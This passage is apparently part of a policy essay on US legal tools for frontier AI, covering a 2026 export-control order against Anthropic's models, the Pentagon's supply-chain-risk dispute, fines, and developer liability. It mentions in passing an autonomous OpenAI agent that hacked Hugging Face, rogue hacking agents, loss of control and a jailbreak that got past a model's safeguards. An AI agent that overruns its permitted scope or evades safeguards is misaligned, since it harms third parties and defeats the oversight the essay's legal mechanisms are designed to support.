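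In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers to report their largest AI training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Consumer protection law could help enforce companies' safety policies, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publishes a promise and secretly breaks it. But the Commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

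Mark and Scher think emergency legislation may let the government restrict a dangerous model in a true emergency. Such legislation is a poor basis for a framework meant to let the government act before an emergency. The remaining options are export controls and procurement law, and the administration tried both.

### The export-control letter of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against its use for hacking. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Another American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to press reports summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export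 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters later saw a copy, and a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

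Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Few executives would test a doubtful legal theory when a wilful violation of export law can carry up to 20 years in prison.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record supports concern about that risk, given the models' reported capabilities.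 But the regulation is tied to particular countries, and the firm found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

The weakest step was treating remote access as an export. Anthropic's customers send requests to its computers and get answers back, but they never receive the model. The department's own export bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the bureau did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the directive went beyond the statute. Such challenges are harder because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

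Outsiders could not judge the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The company said that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported it in an open letter two days later.

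On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. Four days later he lifted all the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X: "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn." He added that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

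As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. A letter about exporting two models therefore gave the department influence over future models, on terms that Congress had never considered.

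The letter took effect within hours, which is the speed a government would want if it had found a truly dangerous flaw. But it was poorly suited to the danger, because even if Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, an American criminal could have gone on using the jailbreak. Mayer Brown suggests a better use of the existing law. The department would publish a control stating the technical parameters of concern, so that every developer could see which models needed a licence.

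### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this account of the meeting, which is undisputed. Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to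 national security or essential to it.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after both announcements. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic's chief executive in an email about their contract talks that "I think we are very close here."

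Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an order on 26 March barring agencies from carrying out Trump's directive (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

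Lin also found that Hegseth had misused the statute, section 3252 of the military code. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth's letter stated this finding, but nothing in the record showed which measures he had considered. The section gives the Secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business.

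The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, whose definition covers manipulation by any person, not only an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling but held that the statute before it required no bad motive.

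Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

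This is imperfect evidence about safety regulation, because the Pentagon was acting partly as a customer, and Lin accepted that it may choose its own suppliers. But an agency with power over frontier models would have similar discretion and face similar temptations. Two courts examined largely the same conduct and reached opposite results, in part because the two definitions differ by a few words. If a new statute let an agency restrict any model that "poses a risk to national security", a company that refused to remove its safeguards could meet that test as easily as a company that had none.

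### An agency's order or a court's

A statute can let the agency order a remedy and leave the company to challenge it, or it can require the agency to persuade a judge first. Under the EU's law, which takes the first approach, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the provider can then challenge the order in the EU's courts. Anthropic's June framework lists the second approach as an option for legislators, in which the agency could obtain a remedy only by suing.

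Whether the agency can act before going to court largely decides who bears the burden of delay. If the agency acts first, the company loses sales while it litigates, even if it eventually wins. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation lost it billions of dollars in business. Such losses also give a company a strong reason to accept conditions that no court would have imposed, as Anthropic may have done in June. If the agency must go to court first, the public bears the risk while the judge decides.

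Speed matters because the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than a week. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Trump's directive, and her final ruling took six months, but courts can act faster. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day if the applicant has its evidence ready, and such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. An agency with its own testers should be able to have that evidence ready. On 12 June, by Anthropic's account, officials gave the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A good argument for requiring a court order is that those officials would have had to show a judge their evidence before the models went offline.

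Judicial review only partly protects against abuse, because courts tend to defer to the executive on national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. A statute could send every case to a single court. This would prevent contradictory rulings like those of 2026 and let the court's judges gain experience with the subject, but the outcome of every case would then depend on how much that court tends to defer to the executive.

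Anthropic's framework also includes ways to combine the designs. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, the agency could impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard and could not favour or punish a developer for unrelated reasons. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own assessment of risk.

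The last of these limits would do most to prevent another dispute like the Pentagon's, but it goes too far. It would require the finding of significant risk to come from the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation. If government testers with access to secret weapons research found a danger that both had missed, the agency could not act, even though that knowledge is one of the main reasons for involving the state. It would be better to also count findings by government testers, provided that they used a published method or showed a judge a classified one.

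A workable clause might let the agency restrict a named version of a model for ten days, after which the restriction would lapse unless a judge extended it. The order would state the finding and the section of the statute that it rests on. The agency would have to file in court within two days and would bear the burden of proof. The judge could hear classified evidence in a closed session, where lawyers with security clearances would represent the company. The number of days matters less than having the restriction end automatically if the agency does nothing.

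### What the Constitution allows

Even a clear statute has to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech and, to an uncertain extent, software. In the closest case, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein argued that he could not freely teach or publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, because the government required a licence for such software under its arms-export law. A federal district court ruled that the software was speech. The case ended without a binding precedent, so Mark and Scher treat the status of software as unsettled. They expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model, which researchers use to communicate ideas, but not its weights, which mainly instruct a machine. They also think the First Amendment will cover text that people use a model to write, without giving the model any rights.

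A rule that requires approval before release could still count as a prior restraint, a legal bar on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher distinguish licensing, which they call an administrative prior restraint, from a direct ban on publishing, the classic kind. They expect courts to allow licensing of models if the procedure is fair. The Supreme Court set out the requirements for a fair procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor could hold back a film only for a short, fixed time before a court ruled, and the censor had to go to court and prove its case. If courts treated models as speech, the same reasoning would favour a provisional order with an expiry date over a review with no deadline.

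Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend. A scientific paper is plainly speech, and courts presume that a classic prior restraint is unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might be able to show this for instructions that let anyone remove a model's safeguards against answering weapons questions, but doing so would be difficult for a paper on training models more efficiently, because the possible harm is several steps and perhaps years away.

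The Atomic Energy Act is the usual precedent, because it restricts nuclear weapons information even when private researchers produce it. The best-known test came in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it. Secrecy about AI has a similar practical weakness, because researchers in many countries publish on the same problems. Controlling access to finished models, or paying researchers who agree to keep results secret, would raise fewer constitutional problems than a power to classify whatever researchers discover.

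Due process is the right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. In September 2025, Mark and Scher considered the due process concerns about approval rules negligible, though they advised regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. Lin's ruling a year later makes that advice look more important than their reassurance. She held that the government owed Anthropic a hearing before it acted, because it had not shown any urgency that would excuse skipping one. The D.C. Circuit rejected the company's due process claim under the other statute, so the question is not settled. A drafter can avoid much of the argument by guaranteeing notice and a chance to reply, with an exception for real emergencies that the agency must justify afterwards.

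### Fines

California and New York leave fines to a court, at the request of the state's attorney general. In the EU the European Commission can fine a provider itself. The maximum amounts are also very different:

| Law | Maximum fine | For a firm earning $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million to $3 million |
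| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |

The €15 million figure matters only for firms with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less. It would allow a fine on a well-funded laboratory with no sales, for which 3% of turnover would be zero.

Whether any of these amounts would deter a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. A company that cares only about money will comply if

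probability of detection × fine > gain from the violation.

Take the firm with $40 billion in revenue, and suppose that proper testing would delay its next model by a month. The delay would cost it a fifth of that month's revenue, because some customers would go to a competitor. One month's revenue is $3.33 billion, so skipping the tests gains the firm about $0.67 billion. If it has a 50% chance of being caught and faces the full EU fine, its expected loss is

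0.5 × $1.2 billion = $0.6 billion.

The firm does slightly better by skipping the tests. Running them would become the better choice if the chance of detection rose above 56% or the maximum fine rose to 3.3% of revenue. The firm's size does not affect this result, because the fine and the gain are both proportional to revenue. Under SB 53, the expected fine for a single violation would be $500,000, less than a thousandth of what the firm gains by skipping the tests.

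The share of revenue lost is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If most customers waited for the model, the delay would cost much less and a 3% fine would be more than enough. If testing took two months at the same rate of loss, the firm would gain $1.33 billion and would not be deterred even if it were sure to be caught. Real companies also worry about their reputation and about paying damages, and many of their staff want to do the tests properly. But 3% is the maximum fine, and regulators often impose less.

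Anthropic proposes fines that rise with global revenue and with repeated violations. That would address the main weakness of California's law, but if fines are the only penalty, a rich company can still treat them as a cost of business. Anthropic also lists, as a possible remedy, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation. If the firm in the example had to stop releases for a month while it ran the tests it had skipped, it would lose roughly the time it had saved and pay the fine as well.

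False statements need a separate penalty because they make other violations harder to detect, which weakens the fines for those violations. Anthropic would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required tests and make developers certify each year that they have followed their own safety framework. A statute could require a named executive to sign that certificate and make that person criminally liable for knowingly signing a false one, as American law already does for company accounts. An executive would probably be less willing to risk prison than a shareholder would be to risk a $1.2 billion fine.

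## Making developers liable for harm

A fine goes to the treasury, so a hospital that lost its records in an AI-assisted attack would get none of it. Liability lets the hospital claim compensation from the developer. Expecting to pay such claims also gives a developer what Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release.

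Liability can also cover failures that no regulator foresaw. A testing statute has to specify which tests to run, but a court can consider afterwards whether the developer should have run others. Because courts act only after the harm, though, liability works best as a supplement to testing.

The Trump administration would rely on liability more heavily than that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also reports that David Sacks argues existing liability law works better than new rules. Their argument holds only if existing law can make a frontier developer pay for harm.

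### Negligence and the missing standard of care

Most American injury claims rest on negligence. The victim has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of carelessness in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected loss it would prevent:

burden < probability of harm × size of loss.

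Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that a $300 million monitoring programme would remove the risk. The expected loss is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

so a developer that skips the programme is negligent.

A real jury would have none of these numbers. Courts usually look at what others in the industry do, but frontier developers have few settled customs, and SaferAI's low scores for their written policies suggest that a developer could match its peers without taking much care. A court can find a whole industry careless, as one did in 1932 with tugboat owners who had not fitted radios, but judges may hesitate to do the same with a technology they barely know.

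Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, concludes that it is too early to rely on tort law, the law of civil injuries, while the norms of AI development are still forming. He also fears that different liability rules in each state would hurt smaller developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues against him. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is a leading scholar of how liability could reduce catastrophic AI risk. Courts normally develop a standard of care one case at a time, which supports Weil's position for common harms. Frazier has a point about catastrophes, because society cannot accept the repeated disasters that judges would need to learn from.

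Congress could supply the standard instead. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence, or even proof, of negligence, so minimum requirements for safety frameworks would help victims as well as inspectors. Reuters reported that Senate negotiators discussing a duty of care would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. The company's answer could later become evidence in a lawsuit.

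Victims also need evidence from inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for anyone to establish liability. A plaintiff can obtain internal documents through the court, but usually only after stating enough facts for the judge to let the case continue. Published audits and incident reports would help supply those facts.

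Another remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed that courts presume negligence when a fairly advanced model, for example one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, causes harm. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it took reasonable care. Reversing the burden suits the problem well because the developer holds the records.

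### Product liability

Product liability focuses on the product instead of the maker's conduct. A victim can claim that a product left the factory with a fault, that its design was unsafe or that its warnings were inadequate. A fault in a frontier model is usually a design fault, because every customer gets the same weights. In many states, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For a model that helped a hacker, the alternative might be the same model with a filter that blocks attack code. There may be no comparable fix for a model that pursues its task in ways its developer doesn't understand.

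Courts also have to decide whether a model is a product, since traditional product liability does not cover services and customers mostly use frontier models over the internet. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. The ruling did not decide who should win, and the case concerned a person using a consumer app, which is very different from an attack on a power grid.

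The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue over AI systems. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability. A deployer (a business that uses the model in its own service) could ask to be dropped from the case if the developer is available and solvent. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would also let a court infer a design defect without proof of a specific one, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. That would help victims who can't inspect the model, but juries have little experience of what "ordinarily" happens with frontier models. The bill also allows claims over a "manifestly unreasonable"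 design without defining the phrase.

### Causation, criminals and agents

Under either theory, the victim must prove that the model made a difference. Suppose that 10% of trained attackers would succeed with a certain weapon on their own, and that 12% would succeed with a model's help. Out of every 12 successes with the model, 10 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model was responsible for any one of them is

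2 ÷ 12 ≈ 17%.

Civil courts require proof that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. Statistics alone would meet that standard only if the model more than doubled the success rate, from 10% to above 20%. A smaller increase could still kill many people if enough attackers tried, but no victim could prove causation from statistics alone. Chat logs might provide better evidence by showing that the attacker was stuck until the model solved a particular problem. The developer would have no such logs if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

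A developer may also avoid liability because someone else committed the crime. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime relieves an earlier careless party of responsibility, though usually not when the crime was foreseeable. Frontier developers would struggle to call these crimes unforeseeable, because they warn of them in their own system cards. They might instead invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what others post. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute noted that no court had tested whether Section 230 covers AI output and asked Congress to specify that it does not. Plaintiffs can argue that a model writes new text, while developers can argue that it does so at a user's request.

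Several companies may also have contributed to the harm. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing the human choices behind an AI system through five layers. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* lists these as the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. His scheme helps a court identify everyone responsible, but not decide how much each should pay. Joint and several liability is simpler for the victim, who can recover everything from any one responsible company. That company must then pursue the others for their shares.

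When an autonomous agent causes harm, there may be no criminal to prosecute. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting by itself. Weil told Bloomberg, as Stanciuc relays, that what an agent does might be a crime if a person did it, but that under current law there might be nobody to hold liable. If that includes civil claims, it somewhat overstates the gap, because a victim could still sue the developer for negligence. Hugging Face, for example, could point to the warning signs that OpenAI missed for weeks.

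Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, one of two October proposals that address agents directly, would hold developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing them for that ability, but it could have argued that its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would therefore settle the question of intent but leave the standard of care open to dispute.

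Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would avoid that dispute by making developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. That matters most to victims like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI over the test.

### Why liability weakens for the largest harms

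In the earlier example the expected loss was $1 billion. Suppose the developer has $100 billion in assets, counting everything its owners could lose. Bankruptcy limits what it can pay, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. The developer's own expected cost is therefore

probability of harm × the smaller of the loss and its assets = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

The monitoring programme costs $300 million and prevents $1 billion in expected harm, but saves the developer only $100 million. Without the programme, the other $900 million of expected harm falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the state compensates them. A developer that cares only about money will therefore skip the programme, even if it is certain to lose every lawsuit.

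A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay for a $50 billion loss in full, so liability would give it the right incentive. But losses above $100 billion don't add to its expected cost, because it can't pay more than it has. At a probability of 0.1 percent, a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost it $100 million in expectation, and so would one that killed most of the people who might sue. If the developer moved the risky work into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, and courts respected the separation, its expected cost would fall to $1 million.

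In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms. He still thinks liability suits AI, because the harms will probably be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and companies. This is plausible for a rogue agent that leaves records on its developer's servers, but less so for a pathogen designed with help from several models. Even if a court can trace the harm to a company, that company may not have enough money to pay the damages.

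### Strict liability for the most advanced models

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the familiar examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a tiger. American courts apply the rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are not in common usage and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A risk can be highly significant because the harm is very likely or because it would be very severe, so a nuclear plant qualifies despite its low accident rate.

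Whether frontier AI meets this test depends partly on how a judge describes the activity, because millions of people use chatbots but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, written after the OpenAI incident, argues that courts can already use the doctrine. A statute would remove the doubt about whether they will, which a developer could otherwise reasonably treat as a reason to discount the possibility when deciding how much to spend on safety today.

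Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill. It would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP strictly liable if their models cause at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill would count harm that happens in one event or over any 12 months, so it would cover a long campaign of small attacks, which the FRONTIER Act's single-incident rule might miss. Developers could not defend themselves by claiming that the model acted on its own, and contracts that made their customers cover the damages would be void. Anyone who releases model weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions of the model.

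The bill removes the need to prove carelessness or a defect, but victims must still show that the model caused the harm. Because the developer pays whenever harm occurs, it also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of. Under negligence, it only needs to take the precautions that a court would expect.

But the bill applies only to catastrophes, where limited assets weaken deterrence most. If victims had a 25% chance of proving negligence, strict liability would raise the developer's expected cost from $25 million to $100 million, which is still less than the $300 million programme. The ordinary rules would still cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, for which the developer could easily pay. Trahan proposes strict liability for smaller harms by autonomous agents, where it would do more to deter them.

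### Punitive damages for near misses

Because developers have limited assets, Weil proposes making them pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) identifies two faults in current law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he discusses letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. If a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked causing harm too large to pay for, the damages should reflect that larger risk.

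In the running example, the expected harm that the developer will never pay for is $900 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the same failure will first cause a small accident. Punitive damages that fully made up the difference would be

$900 million ÷ 0.10 = $9 billion.

The developer can afford $9 billion. Its total expected cost becomes $100 million plus 10% of $9 billion, or the full $1 billion, so the monitoring programme is now well worth buying.

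The size of the award depends on the chance of a near miss. If that chance were only 0.5%, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the developer has. Some catastrophes may come without warning, and a developer could suppress small accidents without reducing the large risk. A jury would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that did not happen. Experts for each side could easily differ by a factor of 100, and the award would differ by about as much.

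The Constitution may also prevent an award that large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the small accident did $20 million in damage, that guideline would keep the award below $200 million, far below $9 billion. The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and its potential victim was the company suing it. Weil would need courts to extend the reasoning to a developer that was merely unlucky or careless, and to count potential harm to millions of people outside the lawsuit.

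Very large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, which regulators want reported quickly. A statute could reduce the award for a developer that disclosed the accident within the legal deadline and increase it for one that concealed it. It could also send most of the money to a public fund, since the company that suffered a $20 million breach has no special claim to billions.

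### Minimum assets or compulsory cover

A law could instead require a developer to show that it can pay before it trains or releases a covered model. The required sum could be its own assets, a guarantee from a parent company or insurance. With $300 billion available, the expected cost in the example would rise to $300 million, just enough to justify the monitoring programme. Here is how the options compare:

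| Rule | Calculation | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with a 25% chance of proof | 0.1% × $100 billion × 25% | $25 million |
| Strict liability | 0.1% × $100 billion | $100 million |
| Strict liability with $300 billion in assets or cover | 0.1% × $300 billion | $300 million |
| Strict liability with punitive damages for near misses | $100 million + 10% × $9 billion | $1 billion |

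A $300 billion requirement would exclude almost every company in the world, and a requirement low enough for a new competitor to meet would do little about a trillion-dollar loss. The lower requirement would still be useful against thinly funded subsidiaries, especially if the law also made the parent company liable for their debts. Insurance would improve the developer's incentives only if the premium rose with the risk. Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that victims can't sue has little to insure. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report had suggested that insurance could work alone.

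### Protecting developers from lawsuits

Other proposals would limit liability. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI development, and to protect developers from state penalties for other people's unlawful use of their models. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, this protection would keep developers from being held liable for users' crimes. The proposal would still leave states their general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud, so it is unclear how far the protection would extend.

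The case for such a shield is reasonable. A criminal is more to blame than the company whose general-purpose product he misused, and differing rules across fifty states could make the same model lawful in one state and expose its developer to ruinous liability in another. But nearly every scenario for biological weapons and many for cyber attack involve a criminal user, who is unlikely to have the money to compensate victims. A broad shield would remove developers' liability for these two main risks on the list. It would matter less for loss of control, where no third party commits a crime. Bessent's later statement that creators should be liable for what they generate is hard to reconcile with a broad shield.

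Republicans don't all agree on this either. Two days before the White House published its request, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would also override state AI laws but let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme that would protect certified developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, but not from civil rights or consumer protection claims. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the lowest standard. California's SB 813 follows a similar idea.

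The bargain makes some sense for the largest harms. Liability gives the developer in the example only a tenth of the right incentive, so Congress would give up little deterrence there in return for precautions that someone checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) notes that immunity could also, in principle, encourage companies to be fully open about their practices, because what they disclose couldn't be used to sue them.

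The bargain is much worse for harms that the developer could pay for. Ball's proposal is also meant to cover fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, where liability gives developers close to the full incentive to prevent harm and victims could expect real compensation. The bargain's value also depends on the certifiers, and the Institute for Security and Technology, in its notes on OpenAI's blueprint, lists certified assessors among the things that do not yet exist. If Congress created the shield first, developers would get protection in return for inspections that nobody was competent to carry out. If Congress also protected the certifiers from lawsuits, as the FRONTIER Act does for its licensed evaluators, victims of a bad certificate might have nobody to sue.

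Americans for Responsible Innovation also describes no-fault compensation, which pays people harmed by AI agents regardless of who was to blame. A no-fault fund could offset some of the harm that a liability shield does to victims. It would deter developers only if those with riskier models had to pay more into it.

Anthropic rejects the bargain. Its June framework states that complying with a federal regime should not in itself confer immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption against liability under state law, and that federal law should leave injury claims under state law in place. Anthropic takes this position even though it could be a defendant, but the legal risk is lower while such claims remain so hard to prove. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress would override some state laws on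 risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, a list that does not include ordinary injury claims.

In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of using their own warnings to escape ordinary law through preemption, antitrust exemptions and a regulator of their own. Her criticism applies well to a broad shield from liability, but less well to Anthropic's position, which would still let victims sue.

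Anthropic has the better argument for now. A developer that passed every required test can still show the jury its results, so it benefits from having been careful even without immunity. If Congress later wants to offer more protection, it could have courts presume that a developer took reasonable care, but only while its certificate is current and only if it withheld nothing from the evaluator. The victim could still win by proving that the tests didn't cover a known danger.

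### Defence contractors

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an anonymous November proposal for a hazard scale, notes that legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail in military use, even for risks the companies should have anticipated. Most liability bills overlook this problem. The proposal says the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work.

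It cites no case, but the leading one is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

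A general-purpose model fits the first condition badly, because its developer designs it for everyone and no official approves the weights. The defence becomes stronger if the Pentagon orders a special version or asks the developer to remove a safeguard, as it asked Anthropic to do. The third condition gives developers a reason not to look for failures, because it requires them to warn only about dangers they know of. If the defence succeeded, injured service members would have few other options, because they generally can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service.

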